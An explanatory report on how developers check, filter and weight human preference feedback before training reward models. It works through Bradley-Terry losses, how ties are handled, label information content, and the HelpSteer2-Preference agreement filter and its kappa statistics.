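# Checking human feedback before it is used for training: rubrics, clarification and what filtering discards

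## What it means to check feedback before training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of post-training, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human approval. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

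The reward model learns from any mistakes in the judgments, so many developers inspect the judgments first. A feedback check, which some authors call a "filter" or "gate", is any rule by which developers accept, reject, return or down-weight a piece of feedback before training. How the large laboratories do this is mostly unknown. In a chapter on preference data, Lambert calls the collection of such data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders therefore know about checks mainly from the few datasets and experiments whose makers wrote them up.

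### One preference pair, from screen to score

In an invented example, an annotator, a person paid to judge answers, sees the prompt "Explain to a new tenant how to bleed a radiator" with two answers below it. Answer A gives five short steps. Answer B gives the same steps but opens with a warning to switch off the heating and let the radiator cool, and is twice as long.

The annotator now compares the two answers. Many screens offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and our annotator marks B as slightly better. This creates a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one labeled "chosen" (here B) and the other "rejected" (A). "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred B to A. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong and a reward model can still learn from the comparison.

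Some projects also require a justification, which is the annotator's written reason for the choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) required one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Our annotator writes, "B tells the tenant to turn the heating off first. A doesn't, and the water could scald them."

The check that follows might compare this annotator's choice with the choices of others who saw the same pair, or test whether the written justification names something that is really in the answer. If the pair passes, the developer usually discards most of what the annotator supplied before training. According to Lambert, the common practice is to reduce the scale to chosen and rejected, so that "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. The standard training formula doesn't use the justification either, so in the ordinary set-up it can affect training only by helping to decide whether the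 pair passes the check.

### The training loss

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and sets the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j at i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula simplifies to

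P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probability.

For one preference pair the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

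Here r_chosen is the reward model's score for the answer the annotator chose, given the prompt, and r_rejected is its score for the other answer. σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss large when that probability is small. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

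Suppose the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of choosing B is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had clicked A by mistake, the probability of the recorded choice would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17.

A fair argument for checking feedback before training is that a wrong label can have a much larger effect than a correct one. The gradient on the gap between a pair's two scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If the better response already leads by three points, that factor is about 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a wrong one, which pushes the gap in the opposite direction. One wrong label therefore cancels about twenty correct ones.

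The same formula also gives a reason for restraint in filtering. If ten annotators judge the radiator pair and seven choose B, the loss over their votes is lowest when B leads by log(7/3), about 0.85 points. At that gap, the model predicts a 70% chance of an annotator choosing B, which matches the votes. The three votes for A are useful because they keep the gap small enough to reflect how close the two answers are. If a developer deletes them, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so B's lead grows until something else in the training stops it.

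According to *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). They also concern several qualities at once, which a single score reduces to one number. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if every annotator were careful.

### Vague, ambiguous and disputed feedback

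Feedback can be weak in ways that call for different treatment, and filters tend to lump them together.

Vague feedback leaves out what was good or bad. If the annotator had written "B is just better", nobody could tell whether they chose B because of the warning about hot water or because they generally like longer answers.

Ambiguous feedback contains some information, but it can be read in two or more ways that have different consequences for training. Suppose the annotator writes that A is "too basic". The annotator may mean that A leaves out something the tenant needs, in which case the model should learn to include more, or that A sounds condescending, in which case the model should learn to change the tone but keep the content.

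In a disputed comparison, competent annotators choose differently. One picks B because of the scalding risk. Another picks A because a tenant standing at the radiator with the key in hand wants five steps and no preamble. Both reasons are specific and unambiguous, but the choices still conflict.

An agreement filter removes items on which annotators differ by more than a set amount, so it keeps "B is just better" if every annotator chose B but discards the two well-argued judgments. Yet few published filters test vagueness directly. Most test agreement or strength of preference, probably because votes are easier to compare than reasons.

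Disagreement can also come from label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the person would have chosen with care and full information. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) report that doctors grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease agreed with each other 55.4% of the time. When the same doctor graded the same image again some time later, the two grades matched only 70.7% of the time. These figures do not carry over to chatbots, because a preference between two answers may not have a correct value as a retinal grade does. But they show that a split vote is poor evidence of a real difference of opinion, since even one person can label the same item differently at different times.

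After checking a piece of feedback, the developer can accept it, reject it, ask the annotator for more, or keep it at a lower weight. Asking for more suits vague or ambiguous feedback, because the annotator knows what is missing and can answer a question like "What is too basic about A?" in a sentence. It helps less when annotators disagree about a comparison, because they will probably give better reasons but remain split. Keeping an item at a lower weight means multiplying its loss by a number below one, so that it affects the scores less. Rejection is the simplest option to carry out, but the only one that loses the item altogether.

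Commercial arrangements favour rejecting feedback over clarifying it. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality. By the time the buyer reads a comment such as "too basic", the person who wrote it may be on another job and unavailable to explain it.

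### Two uses of the word "rubric"

A rubric is a written list of criteria. For feedback, the criteria might be that the justification names a feature of one of the answers, that the answer has that feature, and that the reason supports the choice. "B is just better" fails the first criterion. Annotators can also consult the rubric while they write, which prevents some weak justifications.

In recent work on language models, "rubric" usually refers instead to a list of criteria for scoring the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The idea grew out of training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where a program compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to tasks with no single right answer by writing several weighted criteria for each prompt. The older method is the special case with one criterion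 and a weight of 1.

Lambert gives a full example of a rubric. The prompt asks the model to answer as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries, and the rubric has ten criteria. Five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The other five are principles, such as clarity and engaging language. In his account, a supervising language model assigns the scores, so no person judges the individual answer.

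Answer-scoring rubrics have spread quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers their use for open-ended questions, including a system that gathers criteria for each question from the web. It also covers mathematics, where criteria can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have used rubrics to build preference data for models that handle images as well as text. Even there, the rubric judges answers rather than checking human judgments about them.

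A bad criterion is much harder to spot in a rubric for checking feedback than in one for scoring answers. When the rubric scores answers, the model learns to satisfy the bad criterion, and someone may notice the odd answers that result. A bad criterion for feedback instead keeps certain human judgments out of the training set.

### What a rejected label was worth

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much information a doubtful label carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Here, the question is which of two responses the annotator would prefer after careful thought, and the label is a noisy report of that preference. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) models online workers in this way, as channels that pass on the true answer or flip it with a known probability.

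Let the label be right with probability p, let errors be equally likely in both directions, and let A and B be the better answer equally often. The label then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

In *Lecture 14* of a university course on information theory, Roweis (2006) derives the formula by subtracting H(p), the uncertainty that comes from error, from the one bit of total uncertainty in a balanced label.

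| Share of labels that are right | Bits per label | Labels needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Labels lose information quickly as they become less accurate. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% removes more than three quarters of it, and clever training cannot recover it afterwards. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) argues that noise reduces the information in each label before any correction method begins, which makes the task harder for all of them.

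Guan and colleagues compared noisy labels with clean ones using images of handwritten digits, whose true labels are known. When they changed half of the training labels to a wrong digit at random, the trained network's error rate rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. They also used information content to estimate that 60,000 labels, only 20% of them correct, should be equivalent to about 1,148 clean ones. In practice the figure was about 1,000. This method works only if the errors are random. Annotators of chatbot answers share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which do not average out over many labels. Lambert warns that such biases pass easily into the trained model.

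The formula can also estimate how much information a filter discards. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 labels, 6,000 are 90% accurate and together carry about 3,186 bits, while the other 4,000 are 65% accurate and carry about 264. The total is about 3,450 bits, so a filter that rejects the whole second group removes 40% of the labels but less than 8% of the information.

By this arithmetic, rejecting the weaker labels seems to lose little information, and it can even improve the reward model. The total of 3,450 bits assumes that the developer knows which group each label belongs to and uses that knowledge in training. The ordinary loss treats all labels alike. Treated that way, the 10,000 labels are 80% accurate on average and carry about 2,780 bits, fewer than the 6,000 good ones carry alone. A filter can therefore help a reward model even though it discards real information. A developer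 who can identify the weaker group well enough to reject it could instead keep it at a lower weight.

The total doesn't show what the lost information was about. That matters for coverage, which is the range of prompts, kinds of answer and groups of people still represented in the feedback after checking. If the 4,000 doubtful labels concern the same kinds of request as the 6,000 good ones, in the same proportions, rejecting them hardly changes coverage. But suppose they include every label on requests for advice after a death in the family, where annotators might well hesitate and disagree. The loss is still 264 bits out of 3,450, but it now includes everything the data held about that kind of request. The reward model will still score answers to those requests, but only by generalizing from labels on other subjects, such as recipes and radiators.

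The check removes 40% of the labels in both cases. To find out which case applies, a developer has to count the labels by kind of request, kind of answer and group of annotators before and after the check.

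## Letting annotators decline to choose: from simulated robots to models of ties

Some pairs never get a preference label because the screen lets annotators choose "about the same" or "can't tell" instead of naming a winner. The developer then has to decide what to do with those pairs. An annotator who chooses "about the same" has judged both radiator answers equally good, while one who chooses "can't tell" hasn't judged them, perhaps because they have never seen a radiator key and have no idea which answer would work.

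### "Tie" and "can't tell" in 2017

An early and influential experiment with simulated robots and Atari games already distinguished a tie from an inability to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. The contractors could pick either clip, press "tie" or press "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on an average pair.

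The researchers stored each comparison as two clips and two weights that add up to one. A choice gave the whole weight to the chosen clip, and a tie gave each clip 0.5. They left comparisons marked "can't tell" out of the database.

With weights of 0.5, the training loss is the average of the loss if the first clip had won and the loss if the second had won. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they are three points apart. A tie therefore keeps the two scores close, much as the three votes for answer A did in the radiator example.

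The contractors' instructions show why the researchers treated ties and "can't tell" answers differently. In one task, a simulated cart had to keep a pendulum upright. The researchers told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, and a reward model should learn that. But a pendulum off the screen might be up or down, so a label of 0.5 would rate the two clips as equal without evidence.

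Christiano and colleagues also used a program as an annotator. It compared the true rewards of the two clips and reported a tie when they were equal. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing and so tied. The researchers remark in a footnote that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. They did not test this by training without the ties.

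The researchers also do not report how often contractors pressed "can't tell". In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. If so, contractors may have pressed "can't tell" most often in Qbert, where the agent most needed their labels.

### A method that looks for easy pairs

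More recent work on robot control tries to avoid asking about hard pairs. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed collection of recorded movements. It trains a reward model on people's comparisons of short segments, then trains a controller on the recordings and the reward model's scores. People struggle to compare segments that look alike, so asking about them often uses up a question without producing a winner.

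In most of the experiments the annotator is a program. It adds up the true reward in each segment and skips the pair if the two totals differ by less than

ε × H × r_avg,

where H is the number of time steps in a segment (here 50) and r_avg is the average reward per step in the whole collection. The researchers call ε the "skip rate", but it is a threshold and not the share of pairs skipped. At ε = 0.5 the program skips any pair whose totals differ by less than half of what an average segment earns. How many pairs that removes depends on which pairs the method selects.

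A skipped pair contributes nothing to the reward model. It does help to train a second network, which turns each segment into a list of 16 numbers, or a point in a 16-dimensional space. Two losses arrange these points:

- The ambiguity loss moves the two segments of a skipped pair closer together and the two segments of a decided pair further apart. It ignores which segment won, and on its own it can collapse similar segments onto one point.
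- The quadrilateral loss takes two decided pairs at a time. It draws the two winners together and the two losers together, relative to the distances between winners and losers. Since n decided pairs can form about n² combinations, it gets more out of a small set of labels.

The method then uses the distance between two points to guess whether an annotator could tell the segments apart. It starts with 50 random pairs. It estimates from the labels so far how often the annotator decides pairs at each distance, and draws new candidates mainly from the distances where decided pairs outnumber skipped ones. It then picks the candidates on which several reward models disagree most, and repeats this in batches of 50.

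At ε = 0.5, CLARIFY had the highest average result over six runs on each of the nine tasks. Some of its leads were small, such as on peg insertion, where it succeeded 24% of the time and the runner-up 22%. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 88% of the time on that task, so the learned reward model still fell far short of the true reward.

Mu and colleagues report the share of decided pairs for four of the tasks. The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, which picks the pairs on which reward models' predictions differ most, regardless of how clear the pairs are, and with MR, a plain reward model. Results are success rates, except for walker-walk, which is scored in points.

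| Task | Decided: CLARIFY | Decided: OPRL | Decided: MR | Result: CLARIFY | Result: OPRL | Result: MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dial-turn | 76% | 32% | 47% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 14.5% |
| hammer | 63% | 13% | 50% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| sweep-into | 69% | 26% | 37% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 23.3% |
| walker-walk | 47% | 16% | 36% | 796 | 646 | 323 |

The share of decided pairs can't fully explain the results, because OPRL got fewer decided pairs than MR on every task in the table and still did better on every one. Perhaps one label on a pair that the reward models disagree about helps as much as several labels on obvious pairs. The MR figures should be treated with caution, though, because another table in the paper lists MR at 57.3% on dial-turn with the same threshold and number of labels, about four times the figure in the main results.

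The main test with human labels used walker-walk, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. Each method had three runs with different random seeds and 100 labels per run. The labellers chose a winner in 63% of the pairs that CLARIFY selected and 53% of those that OPRL selected. Their choices matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL, and the resulting controllers scored 421 and 266 points, respectively. CLARIFY also had higher clarity and accuracy in a smaller test on three tasks, with 20 labels in each of three runs.

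This evidence is weak. With three runs, the ten-point difference in decided pairs is barely larger than the spread between runs. The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew what the method was supposed to achieve. The better accuracy is also partly a result of the method's design, because it avoids the pairs that people get wrong. In a separate labelling test, the labellers decided more pairs and made fewer mistakes as the difference in true reward grew, which supports the simulated skip rule.

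### What easy pairs leave out

A reward model trained only on easy pairs can learn that walking is better than falling over. But it gets no labels for which of two good gaits is better, or whether they are equally good. These missing labels matter more as the controller improves, because once it stops falling over, it produces mostly good gaits.

Mu and colleagues found a related problem in a variant that put more weight on clarity by choosing the pairs with the highest estimated chance of being clear. Success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on dial-turn and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweep-into. They suggest that the selected pairs were too similar to each other, so the annotator's answers covered less, even though they were easier to give.

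*SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, gives a reason to expect problems later in training too. Training a reward model only on win-lose pairs widens the score gap between good and bad videos but doesn't constrain how scores vary among the good ones. Some good videos may then get high scores by accident, and a video generator trained on those scores will learn to make similar videos, whether or not people like them.

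The alternative to skipping close pairs is to record them as ties. LiRE, one of the methods in the CLARIFY comparison, normally gives ties a label of 0.5, but Mu and colleagues excluded them for every method. Their results therefore don't show whether the skipped pairs would have been more useful as ties.

*RENEW* (2026) compares deleting ties with labelling them 0.5, for models that predict what happens next in simple environments such as mazes and sliding puzzles. The annotator was again a program, which reported a tie when two predictions had exactly the same error. With 10,000 labels and five runs, the two methods gave similar results, and neither was consistently better. Exact ties between predictions are a narrow case, but the result is a reason not to assume that ties always help.

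### A third outcome in the Bradley-Terry model

A label of 0.5 is a workaround, because the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a third, the tie. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences, and so declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold.

Let the gap be A's score minus B's, and let x = e^gap. The tie parameter θ is 1 or more, and a larger θ makes ties more common. Then

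P(A wins) = x / (x + θ)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θx)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)x / ((x + θ)(1 + θx)).

At θ = 1 ties disappear and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. The first formula equals σ(gap − log θ), so an answer's score must exceed the other's by log θ for it to have an even chance of winning. If two answers are equally good, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half at θ = 3.

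Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use this model to work out what happens when the screen has no tie button. They assume that annotators who would have pressed "tie" pick an answer at random. If θ = 3 and the true gap is 0.5, then with a tie button 35% of annotators choose A, 17% choose B and 48% declare a tie. Without one, the 48% split evenly, so A gets 59% of the votes and B gets 41%. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those votes underestimates the gap as 0.38.

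For a true gap g, their general result is

fitted gap = g + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to g, so forced choices shrink the preference without reversing it. It shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 points at θ = 3. These results depend on the coin-flip assumption. If annotators who see no difference tend to choose the longer answer, their votes don't cancel, and the reward model learns a preference for length.

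Liu and colleagues argue that ties are common by pointing to pairs of answers with tiny average gaps across ten reward models, all trained on a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The average gap is 0.0027, and there seems to be little reason to strongly prefer either answer. But an average near zero can also come from people with strong and opposite preferences, and removing pairs with near-zero averages, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* does, doesn't distinguish such disagreements from ties.

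The paper also offers a correction that undoes the shrinkage during training. On a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60% at θ = 5, the best value tried. On a larger model, two language models acting as judges chose the corrected version's answers in 56% and 54% of decided comparisons.

Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties to test this on, which they call the main limitation. When they asked the same two judge models which pairs in the Anthropic data were equally good, one marked 847 and the other 3,553 out of more than 160,000, or at most about 2%. At θ = 5, the formula predicts a tie two thirds of the time when the answers are equally good, and 38% of the time when they are two points apart. The correction may well help, but θ = 5 looks more like a useful training setting than an estimate of how often anyone sees a tie.

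Developers of video models have also adopted the three-outcome model. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses it to train a reward model, with a tie parameter of 5, on the grounds that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos.

### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It divides the probability the model now assigns to an answer by the probability the starting model assigned to it. The answer's score is β times the logarithm of this ratio, where β is a constant, and the scores go into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

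Developers who use DPO often discard pairs of similar quality before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether that is necessary. They replaced the Bradley-Terry model with Rao and Kupper's, and separately with one that Davidson proposed in 1970:

P(A wins) = x / (x + 1 + 2ν√x)

P(tie) = 2ν√x / (x + 1 + 2ν√x).

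They set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that in both models half of all equal pairs tie.

The researchers identified the ties automatically instead of asking annotators to mark them. For translation from Chinese and French into English, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations became a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores became a tie. For summaries of online posts, they trained a model by DPO on existing preference pairs and treated the pair with the smallest gap under that model as a tie for each post.

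Adding the tied pairs made translations and summaries worse with ordinary DPO, but not with the tie-aware versions. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model, which usually reduces the risk of odd side effects. The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary DPO, because it had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, however small the difference. The experiment therefore shows the harm of forcing a choice, but not how ordinary DPO would have performed with ties labeled 0.5.

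At β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave unseen tied translations an average gap of 0.7, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly preferred one translation in almost every case, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. This is the lack of constraint that *SoliReward* describes, measured here on text. When training used Rao and Kupper's model and included tied pairs, the average gap was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3.

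Chen and colleagues' tie-aware model identified many more ties than the clear-only model, but fewer clear preferences. Under Rao and Kupper's rule for sorting pairs into wins and ties, it identified 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for the clear-only model.

### What deleting ties does to the scores

People who rank chatbots by user votes also have to decide how to handle ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes two options, which are to give ties their own weight or to drop them and fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The calculation below, which is new to this report, uses Rao and Kupper's formulas to find how dropping ties affects the size of the scores.

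Once the ties are gone, a Bradley-Terry model fits the odds among the votes that remain. Dividing P(A wins) by P(B wins) gives

odds = x(1 + θx) / (x + θ),

and the fitted gap is the logarithm of these odds. In the example with θ = 3 and a true gap of 0.5, x is 1.65 and the odds are 2.11, so the fitted gap is about 0.75. For comparison, the last column uses Liu and colleagues' formula for forced choices.

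| True gap | Share of ties | Fitted gap, ties deleted | Fitted gap, choice forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 11% | 3.98 | 2.54 |

The odds always rise with x, so a better answer still gets a higher score. But deleting ties inflates every nonzero gap by up to log θ, or 1.10 points at θ = 3, because the weaker answer loses a larger share of its wins to ties than the stronger one does.

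If a developer trains a language model on the scores, the inflated gaps push it further from its starting point. A stronger penalty for moving away can offset most of this because the inflation is fairly even, at about 1.5 times for small gaps and 1.3 times for gaps of three points. The penalty can't restore the missing comparisons. When only one annotator sees each pair, as often happens, a single tie removes the pair from the data. At θ = 3, this removes about half of the pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less but only a ninth of those with a gap of three, so easy comparisons are overrepresented in the remaining data.

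The inflation also depends on how people decide that two answers are tied. In Davidson's model, the odds among decided votes are exactly x, so deleting ties leaves a gap of 0.5 unchanged. Forcing a choice does more damage under this model, halving every gap when ν = 1. Developers can find out which model suits their annotators only if they have kept the tie counts. Where 88% of the decided votes favour one answer, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 35% of all votes and Davidson's in 39%, which is a small difference.

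## HelpSteer2-Preference: a written guideline and an agreement filter

The chip maker NVIDIA built a public preference dataset in which annotators could not mark two answers as tied, and described its rules in enough detail for outsiders to work through them by hand. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They also compared the two answers to each prompt, and Wang and colleagues released those comparisons later that year as *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

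For each prompt, the data vendor Scale AI had three to five people independently compare two answers. Each person rated both answers, chose the better one, marked how much better it was and wrote a justification. All the judgments came from people, although models wrote about 94% of the answers.

### The guideline

Wang and colleagues gave the annotators a rubric with four characteristics in order of priority, so that a higher one outweighed those below it:

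1. Instruction following: the answer should do everything the prompt asks, above all the core request. If the prompt asks for a table, that counts here and not under formatting.
2. Correctness: annotators should search the internet when unsure, and treat an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one.
3. Formatting, where the prompt doesn't ask for a particular format.
4. Clarity, with a penalty for irrelevant extra information.

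They also defined the strengths of preference. Scores are negative when the first answer wins and positive when the second does.

| Choice | Score | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | ±1 | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the answers are equal in instruction following and correctness |
| Better | ±2 | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
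| Much better | ±3 | One answer is correct and the other isn't, one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability |
| Neither response is valid | −100 | Both answers fail so badly that picking a winner is pointless |

Two annotators can follow the guideline and still choose different answers in the radiator pair. Both answers give working steps, so the choice depends on whether a complete answer needs B's warning about hot water. An annotator who thinks it does should prefer B on correctness, and can't call the difference slight. Another may regard the warning as an optional extra and the answers as otherwise equal. The tie-break is then to prefer the shorter answer, which is A.

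Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators couldn't avoid choosing and would look harder for differences. Liu and colleagues' coin-flip assumption fails here because annotators who saw no difference were told to choose the shorter answer. If three annotators consider a pair equal and all follow that instruction, they agree perfectly, so an agreement filter can't catch the pair and it enters the training data as a slight preference for the shorter answer.

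Among pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still received a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that direct comparison picks up finer differences than ratings do. That is plausible, but some of the consistency may come from the tie-break.

Annotators were supposed to choose "neither response is valid" only for egregious failures. In the example they saw, someone asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two responses are 8 pm and 10 pm. The correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. The researchers discarded these votes but kept the task if other annotators had preferred one of the responses.

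### How the filter works

The filter came from the ratings project. Wang and colleagues started with three annotators per answer, added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, and kept the three ratings closest to each other. If those still differed by more than two points, they removed the sample, which eliminated about 10% of samples. They chose two points as a compromise between noise and lost data, because annotators can differ in taste as well as misunderstand the task. The vendor also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Across all stages, about half of the individual annotations were left out of the final dataset.

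For preferences, the researchers applied these steps to each task:

1. Keep the three scores closest to each other.
2. Remove the task if the highest and lowest of the three differ by more than two.
3. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number, which becomes the overall preference.
4. Remove the task if the overall preference is 0.

Suppose four annotators give scores of [-3, -1, 2, 3]. The closest three are [-1, 2, 3], which have a spread of 4, so step 2 discards the task. Scores of [-1, -1, 1] have a spread of 2 and pass that step, but their average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, so step 4 discards the task.

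Because no annotator can give a score of 0, the two removal rules together keep a task with at least three usable scores only if the three annotators whose scores are closest chose the same answer. If all three prefer the same answer, their scores lie between 1 and 3 on the same side, so they can't differ by more than two and their average can't round to 0. If the three are on different sides, the only combinations that pass step 2 are [-1, -1, 1] and [-1, 1, 1], and both average to a value that rounds to 0. How strongly the three preferred the answer makes no difference, so a unanimous [1, 1, 1] stays in even though everyone thought the difference slight.

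Scores outside the closest three have no effect on the label. With scores of [-3, -3, 1, 2, 3], the closest three are [1, 2, 3]. The task stays, with an overall preference of 2, even though two of the five people thought the other answer was much better.

Step 2 can never remove a task with five usable scores, because at least three of the five people must be on the same side. With only three people, scores of [-3, 2, 3] have a spread of 6, and the task is removed. So whether a disputed comparison is kept depends partly on how many people scored it. The ratings project added annotators where helpfulness ratings were furthest apart, so some of the most disputed tasks may have had a better chance of being kept than less disputed ones.

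Step 2 removed 10% of tasks. Of the remaining tasks, 22% had an overall preference of 0 and were removed at step 4. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and the rest for validation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger successor, counts 9,125 pairs in the older dataset with the zeros included. That figure implies that about 10,100 tasks entered the filter and about 30% were removed. In roughly 2,000 of the removed tasks, annotators split over a slight difference. In roughly 1,000, they disagreed and at least one had a stronger opinion.

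### Why kappa had to rise

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. They used the quadratic-weighted version:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance.

D_observed is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same task. D_chance is what that average would be if the scores came from unrelated tasks. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring makes large disagreements count for much more than small ones. For example, the squared difference is 36 between −3 and 3, and 4 between −1 and 1.

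Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, which the researchers call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after step 2 and to 0.878 after step 4, both of which they call strong. They conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

If a developer selects scores because they agree and then measures agreement among the selected scores, the result will be high regardless of the scores' quality. The last column of the table gives the kappa after the same filter in the extreme case where three annotators choose at random among the six options without reading the answers.

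| Stage | Kappa, real annotators | Kappa, random choices (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the spread rule (step 2) | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After removing zeros (step 4) | 0.878 | 0.86 |

After filtering, the three random scores left for a task have the same sign and differ by at most two, while scores across all tasks still range from −3 to 3, which is enough to produce a high kappa. This calculation uses the scores' numerical values. If the six options are instead treated as evenly spaced, the two filtered figures are 0.76 and 0.77, still far from zero.

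The raw kappa of 0.489 and the share of tasks left after filtering both show that NVIDIA's annotators were not guessing. If three people chose at random, 25% of tasks would remain, whereas about 70% of NVIDIA's did. The 0.878 doesn't provide this information about the annotators.

Even an accurate kappa can't reveal mistakes that annotators share. In the tasks that passed step 2, annotators preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour the answer they read last. If people do favour the last answer, the filter keeps the resulting labels, since annotators with the same bias agree with each other.

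Kappa also falls when scores vary little. In the ratings project, the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so little disagreement was expected by chance, and ordinary differences between annotators lowered kappa sharply. Kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after all the filtering, compared with 0.791 for helpfulness.

### The reward model with and without the spread rule

A better test of the filter is to train reward models on the data with and without it. Wang and colleagues did this for the spread rule, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score. The overall score is the average of the results for four categories.

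| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Without the spread rule | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Without the spread rule, using every annotator's score | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

The spread rule came with a one-point gain, nearly all of it in Reasoning and Chat-Hard. The researchers conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better than a larger, noisier one.

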